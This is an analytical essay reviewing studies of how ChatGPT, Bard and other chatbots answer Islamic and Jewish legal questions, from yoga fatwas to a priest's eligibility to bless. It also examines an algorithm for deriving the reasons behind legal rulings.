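Jan's figures don't quite support this. He counts eight of the fourteen fatwas as complete prohibitions, but writes that all eight of GPT-4o's errors concerned complete prohibitions. GPT-4o also reported two prohibitions correctly, which would make ten. The conflict comes from the Egyptian, Malaysian and Qatari rulings. Jan's summaries of these leave some room for yoga as exercise, and GPT-4o's answers are close to the summaries, yet he marked all three wrong. If the summaries are right and the marks too harsh, GPT-4o got up to nine of the fourteen right.

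A simpler possible explanation for the direction of the errors is that GPT-4o repeats the most common compromise, without any bias towards leniency. It allowed yoga in some form twelve times out of fourteen. A model that always answered "the exercise is fine, the worship is not" would report every conditional permission correctly and every prohibition wrongly, so all its errors would be permissive. To separate the two explanations, a tester could use a subject on which the familiar answer is strict and a few scholars dissent, such as bank interest. A lenient model would soften the strict scholars' rulings, while one that repeats the familiar answer would wrongly report that the dissenters oppose interest.

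Neither explanation reveals much about legal reasoning, because Jan asked ChatGPT to report rulings rather than make them. Someone worried about a yoga class would more likely ask whether yoga is allowed, and that question has no single right answer when the muftis split roughly in half.

Jan also chose only fatwas that were online, leaving out classical works and private collections, because he thought it unfair to test ChatGPT on texts it could not access. IslamWeb's ruling dates from 2002, and the newest, from Singapore, came out four months before the test. ChatGPT could browse the web, so even the newest ruling was available to it.

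The sample is small, and Jan doesn't mention a second judge. He asked each question only once, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o would give the same answers if asked again. He published links to all fourteen answers, so others can check his marking.

### Why the muftis disagree about yoga

The fatwas disagree mostly about the reason for the ban. Because yoga comes from Hindu religious practice, the muftis worry about *shirk* (giving God partners) and *tashabbuh* (imitating the religious customs of non-Muslims). The Singaporean authority permits yoga once the chants, meditation and spiritual symbols are gone. It reasons that worship is what makes yoga forbidden, so yoga without it is allowed, as wine is once it has turned to vinegar. The Zambian institution holds that even the poses come from idol worship and can't be separated from it. South Africa's Muslim Judicial Council likewise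 objects that yoga began as a path to *moksha*, the Hindu release from rebirth, and still carries that meaning.

Other muftis make finer distinctions. Hatem al-Haj, who wrote the American ruling, adds that people should alter poses that recall Hindu ritual. The Indonesian council divides yoga into three kinds. It forbids yoga with Hindu rituals outright, and it forbids yoga with meditation and mantras under *sadd al-dhari'a*, a principle by which jurists ban an act because it may lead to a forbidden one. It allows yoga that is only exercise, with caution. GPT-4o reported all three categories and the principle correctly, but the council had already published them in 2009.

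This disagreement would make a better test than the one Jan ran. Suppose a physiotherapist who has never heard of yoga designs stretches for back pain, and several happen to match yoga poses. If yoga is banned because it borrows from idol worship, the ban shouldn't cover her stretches, since she borrowed nothing. It might cover them if the reason is that yoga looks like a non-Muslim religious practice. A researcher could give a model the Zambian fatwa and ask what it implies for her patients. An answer that restated the fatwa would ban the stretches, while one that worked from the fatwa's reason would at least raise the question of whether the poses' origin still matters. Muftis would have to answer the same question, since they might disagree about what their own reasons imply.

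### Organ donation, cosmetic surgery and insurance in Turkey

For a Turkish comparison, *Yapay Zekâ Tabanlı Uygulamaların Dini Soruları Cevaplama Yetenekleri*, Çınar and Ekinci (2025) asked ChatGPT about the law directly. They chose 21 questions based on those that people often put to the Supreme Board of Religious Affairs, the Turkish state body that issues fatwas, and avoided complicated ones. They asked GPT-4 and, for many of the questions, also report answers from the older GPT-3.5. They consulted the board's rulings in September 2023, so the chatbot's answers probably date from about then.

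Where the board had not ruled, Çınar and Ekinci planned to use classical law books and recent research as the standard. They cite a board ruling for all but two of the 21 questions. Those two are very old questions about whether someone must make the pilgrimage to Mecca when the road is unsafe and what the law prescribes for sex outside marriage.

On the first question, GPT-4 answered that the duty lapses until the road is safe. This is correct for Malikis and Shafi'is, but in the preferred Hanafi and Hanbali view, the duty remains and only its performance is postponed. GPT-3.5 stretched "safety of the road" to include a shortage of money, which jurists treat as a separate condition. On the second question, Çınar and Ekinci judged GPT-4 broadly right about the penalties but wrong to suggest that the schools might differ on them.

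The board had ruled on the other 19, including all five of the clearly modern ones: organ donation, cosmetic surgery, insurance, divorce by a civil court, and whether paying tax counts as giving alms. GPT-4 did better on these than on the old questions. Çınar and Ekinci judged it broadly right on all five, though they could not confirm one claim. Going by their comments, 11 of its other 16 answers contained an error or an omission. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that bleeding from a wound undoes a Shafi'i's ritual washing, while GPT-3.5 answered correctly.

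The old questions often required a definite rule, such as what one school holds or when a prayer begins. The modern ones were mostly about whether something is allowed, and GPT-4 could answer them by reporting that jurists disagree and giving the main arguments, which is hard to get wrong. Its answers to the modern questions are therefore not good evidence that it reasons well about new problems.

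Such an answer can leave out a lot, as it did on organ donation. In GPT-4's answer, supporters appeal to saving life, while opponents worry about the integrity of the body, respect for the dead and a trade in organs. The board had already ruled on the question, and permits transplants if, among other conditions, competent doctors find them necessary, a living donor loses no vital function, nobody pays for the organ, and the state supervises. GPT-3.5 listed some conditions of its own, including that the donation be voluntary and really help the recipient. Çınar and Ekinci marked both answers correct, although neither included all of the board's conditions.

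The answer on cosmetic surgery came closer to describing a legal method. According to GPT-4, jurists work from general principles where no text settles a matter. Its answer distinguished operations that treat an injury or deformity, which jurists usually allow, from operations for beauty alone, which many forbid as changing what God created. The board makes much the same distinction. But Çınar and Ekinci could not verify GPT-4's claim that some jurists allow surgery for beauty on grounds of personal freedom and control over one's body. Some jurists may argue this way. If none do, GPT-4 presented an idea from modern ethics as an opinion within Islamic law.

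Çınar and Ekinci suspect that ChatGPT relies more on recent articles, fatwa boards and websites than on the Quran, hadith and classical books. They note, for instance, that when ChatGPT listed freeing a slave among the penances for a broken oath, it described slavery as illegal in most places. The board leaves that penance out, and Çınar and Ekinci call the board's answer incomplete. The omission seems sensible, though, because nobody who consults the board could free a slave. Comparing answers with a complete statement of the classical law can penalise a mufti for adapting to his audience.

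Çınar and Ekinci give ChatGPT an overall mark of 4 to 5 out of 10, while ChatGPT rated its own general accuracy at 8 to 9. Both figures are impressions. Çınar and Ekinci chose the questions, judged the answers themselves, and give no formula for their mark. They also used the board as their only standard, although other muftis differ on some questions, such as insurance.

### Bank interest in Indonesia

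*Evaluating AI-Generated Fatwas* (Billah, Azhari and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from ChatGPT and Bard, then Google's chatbot, with rulings by Indonesia's two major Muslim organisations, Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah. Both chatbots received the same prompt, which requested a fatwa on bank interest with evidence from the Quran, hadith, consensus and analogy, a method of ijtihad, and the opinions of early and later scholars.

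ChatGPT said it had no authority to issue a fatwa and did not commit to a ruling. It listed verse numbers without quoting the verses. In its section on analogy, it mentioned only that some scholars connect modern situations with the usury (*riba*) of classical texts, without giving the reason for the connection.

Bard did produce an analogy between bank interest and usury. Its answer classed interest as forbidden because the two share a reason, namely an addition to the loan that has nothing to do with the use of the asset. It also included the opposing argument, that interest pays for a service by the bank and so has a different reason. The answer has the right parts for an analogy, including an objection to the supposed reason, but jurists had been making both arguments for decades, so Bard could have reproduced them from existing texts.

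The rest of Bard's answer was less impressive. It quoted a Quranic verse that does not exist. It also attributed one sentence, that bank interest is usury, to each of Malik, al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal. These jurists lived in the eighth and ninth centuries, long before modern banks. They ruled on usury, and later jurists argued that the ruling covers savings accounts. By crediting that conclusion to the earlier jurists, Bard made an analogy look like a precedent, so a reader would not know there was an argument to check.

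The two Indonesian organisations disagreed about interest. Nahdlatul Ulama recorded three opinions in 1927, that it is forbidden, permitted or doubtful, and again recorded three in 1992. Muhammadiyah ruled in 2006 that it is forbidden, citing six verses and five hadiths. Muhammadiyah likened interest to usury because both are unjust, which is not the reason Bard gave. The two reasons lead to the same verdict on ordinary interest but could lead to different verdicts in other cases. For example, interest that only makes up for inflation is still an addition, but the lender could argue that it is not unjust.

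The two organisations also use different methods. Billah and colleagues write that Nahdlatul Ulama starts from authoritative law books and adopts an opinion if it finds one there. On interest it used *ilhaq*, which they explain as comparing a new case with one that scholars have already decided. Much of its work therefore consists of deliberately looking up precedents. A chatbot that restates the nearest ruling resembles Nahdlatul Ulama more than Muhammadiyah, but Nahdlatul Ulama names the book it relies on, so others can check whether the old case fits.

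Billah and colleagues conclude that AI cannot answer truly novel questions as a mufti would. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it asked about bank interest, which Nahdlatul Ulama had been debating for nearly a century. They base the conclusion on the view that AI matches the words of a question against a stored database. That describes a search engine better than a language model, which can write sentences that appear in no database, as Bard did when it invented a verse. The study used one prompt and two chatbots from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

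### Cryptocurrency in Malaysia

Muftis have had less time to write about cryptocurrency because it is a newer subject. *Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa* (Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues, 2026) compares Malaysian fatwas from 2018 to 2024 on economic, technological and social questions with ChatGPT's answers to similar questions. It examines both for legal derivation, legal maxims, public interest and the broader purposes of the law.

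Meerangani and colleagues found that ChatGPT could relate cryptocurrency to existing legal categories. It summarised opinion from around the world, using the bans on usury and on excessive uncertainty in contracts (*gharar*), and arguments from public interest. But it typically left out the reasoning of Malaysian fatwa councils, which consider the country's financial regulations and the guidelines of its Shariah Advisory Council. They conclude that ChatGPT can describe and interpret Islamic law but does not derive rulings from it.

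The evidence for this is thin. The method and results sections don't give the prompts, the version of ChatGPT, the number of questions or the result for any single case. Without the prompts, readers can't judge how serious the missing Malaysian material is. A worldwide summary is a reasonable answer to a general question about cryptocurrency, but a poor one if the question came from an investor in Kuala Lumpur. One of the four authors works for the mufti's office whose fatwas were a main standard of comparison. Part of the paper's case against ChatGPT is that it lacks intention and moral responsibility. These may matter to its authority, but comparing texts can't measure them.

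The Malaysian fatwas were already published, so an altered case would be more informative here too. Suppose a council forbids a digital token because buyers can't tell what they own, and a new regulation then entitles every holder to one gram of stored gold. The objection about uncertainty is now weaker, but jurists apply the law of usury to sales of gold and generally require both sides to hand over what they owe at once. If a model works from the reasons for the ruling, its answer should drop or weaken the first objection and address how quickly the buyer gets the gold.

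## Broyde's test of ChatGPT on an unprecedented question of Jewish law

The comparisons with muftis relied almost entirely on questions that jurists had already answered. In 2023, Michael Broyde, a rabbi and law professor at Emory University who co-wrote the 1991 survey on electricity, tried a question he considered novel. He used a paid ChatGPT subscription to ask GPT-4 whether a Jewish priest in a same-sex marriage may give the priestly blessing. In *AI and Jewish Law*, Broyde writes that virtually no earlier work discusses the question directly. He had just written a legal article on it, so he knew the sources and had already reached his own answer.

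### Which sins disqualify a priest

A Jewish priest (*kohen*) is a man descended from Aaron, the brother of Moses, through the male line. At certain services, priests raise their hands and bless the congregation with words from the Book of Numbers. Some rules apply only to priests. For example, a priest may not marry a divorced woman, and he may touch a dead body only if it is a close relative's.

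Most sins do not stop a priest from giving the blessing. Peninei Halakha's *Those Eligible and Ineligible to Perform Birkat Kohanim* explains that the blessing comes from God and does not depend on the priest's merit. Giving it is also a commandment, so a sinful priest who stayed away would be adding another sin. The legal article, Broyde's *May a Kohen in a Same-Sex Relationship Duchen?* (2023), sets out the offences that do disqualify him:

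- He has killed someone. The Talmud bases this on a verse in Isaiah in which God ignores outstretched hands that are full of blood.
- He has worshipped idols.
- He has broken a rule that applies only to priests, such as the ban on marrying a divorcee.
- He breaks the Sabbath in public. Authorities disagree about this one, and several leading rabbis of the twentieth century let such a priest give the blessing.

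The ban on sex between men applies to every Jewish man, so Broyde counts it among the sins that do not disqualify a priest. He concludes that a priest in a same-sex marriage may give the blessing if he keeps the Sabbath and the priestly rules. A community could still ask him not to give it under *migdar milta*, which lets rabbis restrict something permitted when the times require it.

The distinction between priestly and general offences depends on why the law penalises a priest who marries a divorcee. The Mishnah, the collection of laws at the core of the Talmud, barred such a priest from serving in the Temple but did not mention the blessing. Later rabbis extended the ruling to the blessing, for different reasons. The commentator Mahari Abuhav wrote that a priest who stays married to a divorcee is in rebellion at every moment. Taken alone, that reason would seem to disqualify a priest in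 a same-sex marriage too. The *Levush*, a sixteenth-century code, instead explains that the priest has desecrated his priestly sanctity, which only a priestly offence can do.

Rabbis also disagreed about whether a forbidden sexual act should disqualify a priest because killing and idolatry do. Jewish law requires a Jew to die rather than commit any of the three, so one might expect all three to disqualify a priest. Joel Sirkis, a Polish rabbi who died in 1640, rejected this argument because no verse disqualifies a priest for sexual sins. *Magen Giborim*, a later commentary, accepted it.

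### The texts that ChatGPT received

Broyde gave ChatGPT the Hebrew texts from his legal article one at a time and asked it to translate each one for halakhic scholars. He left out passages of fewer than 20 words. In the same conversation, he then asked for about 500 words on whether the priest may give the blessing, "now that you have seen all these texts".

According to Broyde, none of the texts discusses a priest in a same-sex marriage, but one comes close to deciding the case. The *Shulchan Aruch HaRav*, a code by the founder of the Chabad movement, states that even forbidden sexual relations do not stop a priest from giving the blessing, whether or not he has repented. Two paragraphs later, it limits this rule to commandments that bind priests and other Jews equally. GPT-4 only had to apply the rule to the ban on sex between men, which binds all Jewish men. That task is more like dividing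 an estate among an unusual set of heirs than deciding who should bear a shortfall that the Quran does not mention.

The question was also rare rather than unprecedented, since a footnote in Broyde's legal article lists rabbis who had addressed it. One of them advised an Orthodox man in a same-sex relationship to leave the room before the blessing, and quoted the chief rabbi of Afula as permitting such men to give it. Another, Yisrael Pesach Feinhandler, held in a responsum printed in 2018 or 2019 that the law permits them to give it, but opposed it in practice. Broyde did not give ChatGPT the short passages in this footnote, so the model may never have had access to those answers.

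### From permission to ineligibility

Broyde made five requests in a row. The table shows each answer's conclusion and how many works it named from those he had supplied.

| Request | Supplied works named | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 words | 4 | He "may technically still be allowed" |
| Regenerate the answer | 4 | The texts imply that he may, but a rabbi must decide |
| "Even more complex analysis" | 3 | The sources give no definitive answer |
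| About 2,500 words | 0 | Many authorities would probably consider him ineligible |
| The strongest case for prohibition | 0 | There are strong reasons to prohibit it |

The first answer listed priestly offences and public Sabbath-breaking as exceptions, and argued that same-sex relations are a serious sin but, unlike those offences, do not change a man's status. Broyde considers this the core of the reasoning the question needs, but it differs slightly from the reasoning in his texts. In one of them, a responsum, the medieval Spanish rabbi Solomon ibn Adret writes that when a priest marries a divorcee, his children lose their priestly status but he does not. Rabbis keep him from the blessing as a penalty.

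"Regenerate" makes ChatGPT write a new answer to the same request. The second answer came closer to the legal point by noting that the ban on same-sex relations is not limited to priests. It then called the relevance of the rule about priestly offences "uncertain", although the previous point had already settled whether that rule would apply. Broyde thought this the best of the answers but faulted it for finding tension between three works that all seem to permit the blessing when a priest's relationship breaks no priestly rule. Asking twice is also a small version of the repetition test. The verdict stayed roughly the same, but the main reason changed from the man's status to the kind of offence.

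When asked for more complexity, GPT-4 gave a less decisive answer. It repeated the distinction between priestly and general offences, then weighed it against public opinion. It cited *Yalkut Yosef*, a modern Sephardic code, as disqualifying a priest whom the public despises. In the legal article, the exception for a priest whom the community hates comes from a different work, *Piskei Teshuvot*. The passage the article quotes from *Yalkut Yosef* lets a priest give the blessing even when people complain about his sins. GPT-4 may have confused the two works, unless the conversation included a longer extract.

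The third answer also mentioned modern authorities who distinguish between homosexual acts and being homosexual. Broyde writes that the model must have derived this distinction on its own, since his texts do not contain it. But the answer credits the idea to other people, and it was common in public debate before 2021, when the model's training data ended. The distinction also helps little in this case, because Broyde assumes that a married couple has a sexual relationship, as does the model's next answer.

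The essay was meant to be 2,500 words but came to about 1,000, and it named no rabbinic works. It described three opinions without saying who held them. The first was that a public sinner is unfit to give the blessing because he desecrates God's name, the second that only priestly offences disqualify a priest, and the third that a sinner can regain his fitness by repenting. The supplied texts take the second position, but the essay gave it no special weight and concluded that many authorities would probably exclude the priest.

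The change may be due to the request, which did not mention the texts. The conversation's length may also have mattered. Aspaqlaria's *PoseiqGPT?* (2023), an open letter to Broyde from a programmer, points out that ChatGPT processes the whole conversation again each time it replies. Models of that period could handle only a limited amount of text, so the early translations may have dropped out. On either explanation, GPT-4's permission depended on the texts.

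Broyde had asked GPT-4 for the strongest case against the priest, so its last answer is not a further change of mind. The case is still weak. It rests mainly on the claim that a serious violation of the Torah can disqualify a priest "according to several authorities", and it doesn't address the *Shulchan Aruch HaRav*, which rules the opposite for sexual sins. The legal article contains better material, such as *Magen Giborim*'s comparison with killing and idolatry. It also contains an argument that combines two opinions. Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, held that men have sex with men out of rebellion against God rather than desire, and an eighteenth-century commentary treats anyone who sins out of defiance as a non-Jew. Broyde rejects the first opinion as contrary to science and reports that most authorities reject the second, but someone arguing for prohibition would need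 them. GPT-4 used none of this material, though it may have received an earlier version of the article than the surviving one, which dates from November 2023.

### A wrong citation and a stretched concept

In arguing for prohibition, GPT-4 cited page 32a of the Talmudic tractate Berachot for cases in which priests lose the right to give the blessing through "various transgressions". The passage is on 32b, as Sefaria's *Israeli War Veterans and Nesi'at Kapayim* confirms, and it concerns priests who have killed. The wrong page number is a minor error, but the wrong description is more serious because it turns a narrow rule about killing into the general rule on which GPT-4's argument depended. Broyde does not mention either error in his commentary on the answer.

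He pays more attention to *marit ayin*, which GPT-4 introduced without finding it in his texts. In the Talmud, the concept covers a permitted act that looks forbidden to an onlooker. GPT-4 first applied it to the marriage, on the grounds that the marriage might signal that Jewish law condones homosexual relations. The concept does not fit there, because Jewish law actually forbids the relationship. GPT-4 then applied it to the blessing, on the grounds that the blessing might suggest that the community approves of the marriage. This fits somewhat better, since letting the man give the blessing is permitted and only looks like approval.

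Broyde acknowledges that this is the colloquial use of the term, not the rabbinic one, but he still sees aspects of reasoning in how GPT-4 generalised the idea to public perception. However, a model that learned the word from modern websites would also use it loosely, because many people there do. None of the five answers mentions *migdar milta*, a more suitable principle that the legal article already discusses, with a long quotation in which Feinstein applies it to the priestly blessing.

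### Wolpe's answer without the texts

Paul Wolpe, a colleague of Broyde's at Emory, asked GPT-4 nearly the same question from his own account without supplying any texts. He first asked whether ChatGPT keeps texts from other users' conversations, and it answered that it does not. A model's description of its own workings is weak evidence, but its answer to the legal question showed no trace of Broyde's sources.

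According to that answer, traditional interpretations might disqualify the priest, progressive ones might not, and the decision would depend on the community. The main legal requirement it discussed was ritual purity. It cited no rabbinic work and did not address whether the offence was specific to priests. Broyde found it "almost worthless as a matter of Jewish law". He infers that in his own conversation, GPT-4 must have examined the texts and processed them as law.

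The texts clearly made a difference, but they would have done so whether GPT-4 reasoned from them or summarised them, since the *Shulchan Aruch HaRav* nearly states the answer. A test with the same texts and a different marriage would help to show which it did. Suppose a priest divorces and then marries his former wife's sister in a civil ceremony. Jewish law forbids this to every man while the former wife is alive, so a model that had learned only the general rule would let him give the blessing. On Broyde's reading of the law, however, the forbidden union makes the woman a *zonah*, a category that priests in particular may not marry, so the priest is disqualified. The category has no male equivalent, so the argument does not extend to a same-sex marriage. To get both cases right, a model would have to work out how the general ban creates a priestly one.

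### Who chose the sources, and who marked the answers

Before Wolpe's trial, Steven Weiner, a friend of Broyde's, had objected that choosing the sources was much of the work. Broyde had already searched the enormous literatures on the priestly blessing and on homosexuality and picked out the passages that mattered, which left GPT-4 with something like a reading comprehension exercise. Broyde prints the objection and agrees that only further experiments can settle it. Wolpe's result supports Weiner at least as much as Broyde, because GPT-4 did not produce the relevant rulings when nobody had selected them for it.

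RavGPT, which describes itself as specialising in halakha, did no better without help. When Broyde asked it the same question in a single line, it answered that the man may not give the blessing, because priests must observe special marriage restrictions, such as not marrying a divorcee or a convert. Broyde calls this "plainly wrong". It is the mistake one would expect from precedent retrieval. The rulings closest in topic are about priests' forbidden marriages, and RavGPT would have applied their outcome to a marriage that breaks no specifically priestly rule. But its design is unknown, and one answer can't establish that it relied on retrieval.

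Another objection is that GPT-4 may have drawn on online discussion of the question. In an early version of the article, on Canopy Forum, Broyde wrote that, as far as he could determine, nothing published on the question was available online. An anonymous reviewer later pointed him to a few relevant pages, including a Reddit thread and a 2014 Times of Israel piece about being Orthodox, gay and celibate. In the final version, Broyde accepts that such pages probably gave the model some of its ideas, but replies that nobody had applied *marit ayin* to this case before, wherever GPT-4 got the concept. However, the novelty of the application matters little if the concept doesn't fit the case.

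Broyde was also the only judge, and he marked the answers against a conclusion he had already reached. He compares the task to grading law exams and admits that it is "somewhat subjective". His marks are not entirely consistent, since he ranks the long essay below the shorter answers and then praises it as more nuanced. Mordechai Willig, another American rabbi, supported his legal conclusion, telling him that a priest in a same-sex marriage could give the blessing, leaving *migdar milta* aside. But agreement on the verdict doesn't validate Broyde's marks for the reasoning. The test would be more convincing if it used more than one question and if several rabbis marked a mixture of human and machine answers without knowing which was which.

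The open letter from Aspaqlaria argues instead that a model can learn what the law is from texts in a prompt, but can learn how a posek thinks only through training. On this view, GPT-4 with a library of responsa would still imitate a person who has the library but no rabbinic education, so developers would need to train a model on responsa from the start, somewhat as Dicta did. The letter bases this argument on how the software works and reports no experiment. The long essay's balanced tone and appeals to compassion fit the argument well. The first two answers fit it less well, because in them GPT-4 picked up part of a rabbinic argument from the texts it was given.

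Broyde declines to say whether GPT-4 was thinking or "merely 'cutting and pasting'". He claims only that it is a valuable tool for rabbinic reasoning, however it arrives at its results. This claim is easier to defend, but it sets aside the difference between extending a method and restating a ruling. Near the end of the article, he distinguishes two kinds of question. Some have answers that already exist or follow logically from existing sources, and he expects AI to become very good at finding and weighing these. Others have no literature, and a rabbi has to discover new principles through close reading of the Talmud and its medieval commentaries. Broyde places the questions he has examined in the first group, so by his own account he did not test GPT-4 on the hardest kind of new question.

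### GPT-5 and the metaverse

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Broyde wrote that a follow-up on newer versions would be valuable. *Adventures in ChatGPT-4 and Pesak*, by the blogger Ezra Brand, collects questions that he informally tried on ChatGPT between December 2022 and May 2023. One was about *yichud* in the metaverse, a shared virtual world. *Yichud* is the ban on a man and a woman being alone together if they are not married or closely related. The question is a promising test because the ban exists to prevent forbidden sex, and two people in a virtual room may be on different continents. A model that worked from this purpose would have a reason not to extend the ban to them, while one that matched on the words "alone in a room" would extend it.

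Two years later, Brand, in *The Robot Rabbi*, asked GPT-5 for a *chiddush*, or new insight, about the metaverse "in yeshivish style", the mixture of English, Hebrew and Yiddish that students in Orthodox academies speak. GPT-5 proposed that what makes somewhere a "place" in Jewish law is often social recognition rather than walls. A virtual location would then count as a place if it has a stable identifier and its users treat it as bounded. The answer drew several consequences from this, and they are not equally good:

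- People who acquire virtual land by clicking a button own it, because Jewish law recognises the methods of purchase that merchants customarily use. This is the soundest of the three, but it applies an existing rule that already defers to custom, so it needs no new theory of place.
- Privacy settings can do the work of a wall between neighbours. Jewish law treats being overlooked in one's own yard as a real harm, and a user can be overlooked in a virtual room too. Here the reason for the old rule does carry over.
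- Someone who prays in virtual reality should always use the same coordinates, because the Talmud praises having a fixed place for prayer. GPT-5 supported this with a ruling that anywhere within four cubits (about two metres) counts as the same place. That ruling measures physical distance, so it is poor evidence that place depends on convention.

GPT-5 gave this argument first and provided detailed citations only when Brand asked for sources. It then searched Sefaria and other sites for the passages, and its displayed reasoning shows it checking which page of the Talmud contains a particular phrase. GPT-4 had no such check when it answered Broyde and cited the wrong side of a leaf. The passages GPT-5 cited support the old rules, but none shows that the rules extend to virtual places.

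Brand also gave GPT-5 a question from the Israeli rabbinate's exams. One ruling forbids further use of a vessel without holes if someone has salted meat in it to draw out the blood, while another holds that salting does not affect vessels. GPT-5 reconciled them by limiting the second ruling to dry salting, where no blood collects at the bottom. This is a standard kind of rabbinic argument, but examiners ask such questions because authorities have already answered them.

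Brand describes his post as a field report on behaviour and style, and he did not check the answers for fabrications. The metaverse prompt was also a request for something clever rather than a ruling that anyone would follow. In a separate conversation, GPT-5 refused to give him a ruling and offered to summarize the sources for his rabbi.

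## A formal procedure for finding the reason behind a ruling

When Broyde had GPT-4 regenerate its answer, the verdict barely changed but the main reason did. Muslim jurists can settle on one reason using a method called *al-sabr wa al-taqsim* ("examination and division"). The jurist lists every feature of a decided case that might explain its ruling, then eliminates the ones that fail. *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Şabr wa al-Taqsim* (Abdelwahab, 2026) turns a version of this method into an algorithm that runs without a language model.

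### Eliminating the wrong reasons

Suppose the possible reasons for the ban on grape wine are that wine is a liquid, comes from grapes and intoxicates. Muslims may drink water, so being a liquid can't be the reason. They may eat raisins, so coming from grapes can't be the reason either. Grape juice is also lawful, so the reason can't be the combination of the two. That leaves intoxication, so the ban extends to narcotics.

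To eliminate a possible reason, the jurist needs a decided case that distinguishes it from the others. If nobody had ruled on grape juice, the jurist could not tell whether wine is banned because it intoxicates or because it is a liquid made from grapes. The true reason also has to be on the list, or the jurist will end up with whichever wrong one survives.

### From a table of cases to a reason

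Abdelwahab starts with the yes-or-no features that matter in one chapter of law, as one school's reference text defines them. A chapter with *n* features has 2ⁿ possible combinations, and a jurist must supply a ruling for each.

His worked example is dry ablution (*tayammum*), in which a Muslim who cannot wash with water before prayer wipes the face and hands with clean dust. The Shafi'i table has five features: whether the person is ritually impure, whether water is available, whether the person has an excuse for not using it, whether the prayer time has begun, and whether the dust is suitable. Dry ablution is allowed in three of the 32 combinations.

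Eight rows are enough to show the method. They assume that the person is impure and has suitable dust.

| Prayer time has begun | Water available | Excuse | Dry ablution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Not allowed |
| No | No | No | Not allowed |
| No | No | Yes | Not allowed |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not allowed |
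| No | Yes | No | Not allowed |

The program then works in three steps:

1. It checks every feature and combination of features to see whether all the matching rows have the same ruling. Lack of water fails, because dry ablution is allowed in only two of the four rows without water. Lack of water during the prayer time passes.
2. It discards any rule that contains a shorter one. "Prayer time, no water and an excuse" passes the first step, but the excuse adds nothing. Two rules for allowing dry ablution remain: "prayer time and no water" and "prayer time and an excuse".
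3. It separates what these rules share from what they don't. Both require the prayer time, which is therefore a condition (*shart*). Lack of water and having an excuse are the candidate reasons.

On the full table, the program checks 3⁵ = 243 combinations, since each feature can be present, absent or left out. The result is:

allowed = impure AND prayer time AND suitable dust AND (no water OR excuse)

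The second step eliminates features that don't affect the ruling. If a jurist added a feature for whether the dust is red, the table would double to 64 rows, but the ruling would never depend on colour, so this step would remove every rule that mentioned it. Abdelwahab calls the results *candidate* reasons because the table can't show whether a feature fits the purpose of the law. He leaves that judgment to the jurist.

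### Exceptions to a rule

Jurists also recognise *preventers* (*mawani'*), facts that block a ruling even when its reason and conditions are present. For example, a relative who would normally inherit from someone does not inherit if they killed that person. In a table, this preventer appears as a row in which the relative is a killer and the ruling is "does not inherit".

A program using this table would give the right answer but mislabel the exception. Its only rule for inheriting would be "is a relative, a death has occurred, and did not kill", so it would treat not having killed as a condition for inheriting, and killing as the absence of that condition.

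This will happen with every preventer. The algorithm recognises one only if a rule for "no" contains something other than the absence of a condition or reason. If adding a fact can turn a "yes" into a "no", some rule for "yes" must require the absence of that fact. The algorithm can therefore never find a preventer in a complete yes-or-no table. The paper reports that dry ablution has no independent preventer, but the algorithm would have given that result for any chapter. The label "preventer" can matter when the facts are uncertain, because a judge may presume that an heir is not a killer but still ask for proof of kinship.

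The program also derives only one rule for "yes" from the inheritance table, so it has nothing to compare that rule with and can't identify kinship as the reason and death as a condition. Abdelwahab acknowledges this problem and has the jurist choose.

### What the table guarantees

Even with these flaws, a table has advantages over a language model's prose. A program working from a table gives the same answer and the same reason every time, and anyone who disagrees can point to the row they think is wrong. Fanar once gave a mother the correct share of an estate, but its stated reason was that there were children, and there were none. The program can't make that mistake if the user enters the facts correctly. Abdelwahab also suggests comparing the tables of different schools to show exactly where their rulings differ.

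None of this protects against a wrong entry. *Al-Ghasali* (Abdelwahab, 2026), a follow-up on running such tables as software, illustrates how to encode the order of ordinary ablution with a rule that makes a Shafi'i's ablution invalid if the left arm comes before the right. Shafi'i jurists require an order, from the face to the arms, head and feet, but they only recommend starting with the right arm, so a program following this rule would reject a valid ablution.

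A formal proof can also rest on a disputed premise. In the forerunner of this work, *The Algorithm of Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh) with Validation of an Entscheidungsproblem*, Abdelwahab, Daghbouche and Shannan (2014) claim that every religious question has a ruling and that a machine could carry out the deductive part of analogy, though they accept that scholars may always dispute the premises.

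One of its examples is whether a religious retreat in a mosque requires fasting. Everyone agrees that it does if the person vowed to fast. Abu Hanifa also required fasting without a vow, but al-Shafi'i did not. Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that logic supports Abu Hanifa. But their proof relies on the rule that if fasting is necessary either with a vow or without one, it is necessary in general. The two jurists disagreed about that rule, so al-Shafi'i could reject it and still accept every step of the deduction.

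Filling in the table also takes a lot of work. To keep tables small, Abdelwahab lets the result of one chapter count as a single feature in the next. In his example, purification, prayer and pilgrimage need 56 rows in total, compared with 1,024 in a single table. Larger chapters are still a problem. In *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)*, Abdelwahab (2026) warns that sales and marriage may involve dozens of interacting features, and a single table with thirty features would have more than a billion rows.

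### The row for a new case

The more serious limitation for novel questions is that the table must be complete before the program runs. A jurist using the traditional method can work out a ruling for the narcotic from the cases of wine, water, raisins and grape juice. In the formal version, someone must already have entered a ruling for the narcotic, in the row for things that intoxicate but are neither liquid nor made from grapes. The program therefore summarises decisions jurists have already made, without extending them to new cases.

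The program could apply the same steps to a table with gaps, but the resulting rules would conflict. From the four decided cases alone, it would conclude that anything that intoxicates is forbidden. It would also conclude that anything that isn't a liquid is lawful, because raisins are the only such case, and that anything not made from grapes is lawful, because water is the only such case. The narcotic would then be both forbidden and lawful. If the program kept only the rules for bans, it would forbid the narcotic, as a jurist does by analogy. But if the ruling on grape juice were also missing, the program would ban grape juice too, because it would forbid every liquid made from grapes. Abdelwahab does not propose using incomplete tables, and holds that Islamic law has a ruling for every row.

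Abdelwahab handles new cases with the *closed chapter*, a chapter in which a fixed set of concepts can describe every future case. New things fall under old concepts, as unforeseen hardships fall under "excuse". If a case needs a concept that is not on the list, the assumption that the chapter is closed has failed, and jurists must rebuild the table. He claims his results only for closed chapters and does not claim that every chapter is closed. In *Al-Ghasali*, he argues that the chapters on worship are permanently closed because revelation fixed their concepts. He writes that jurists faced with space travel or synthetic materials map them onto existing categories.

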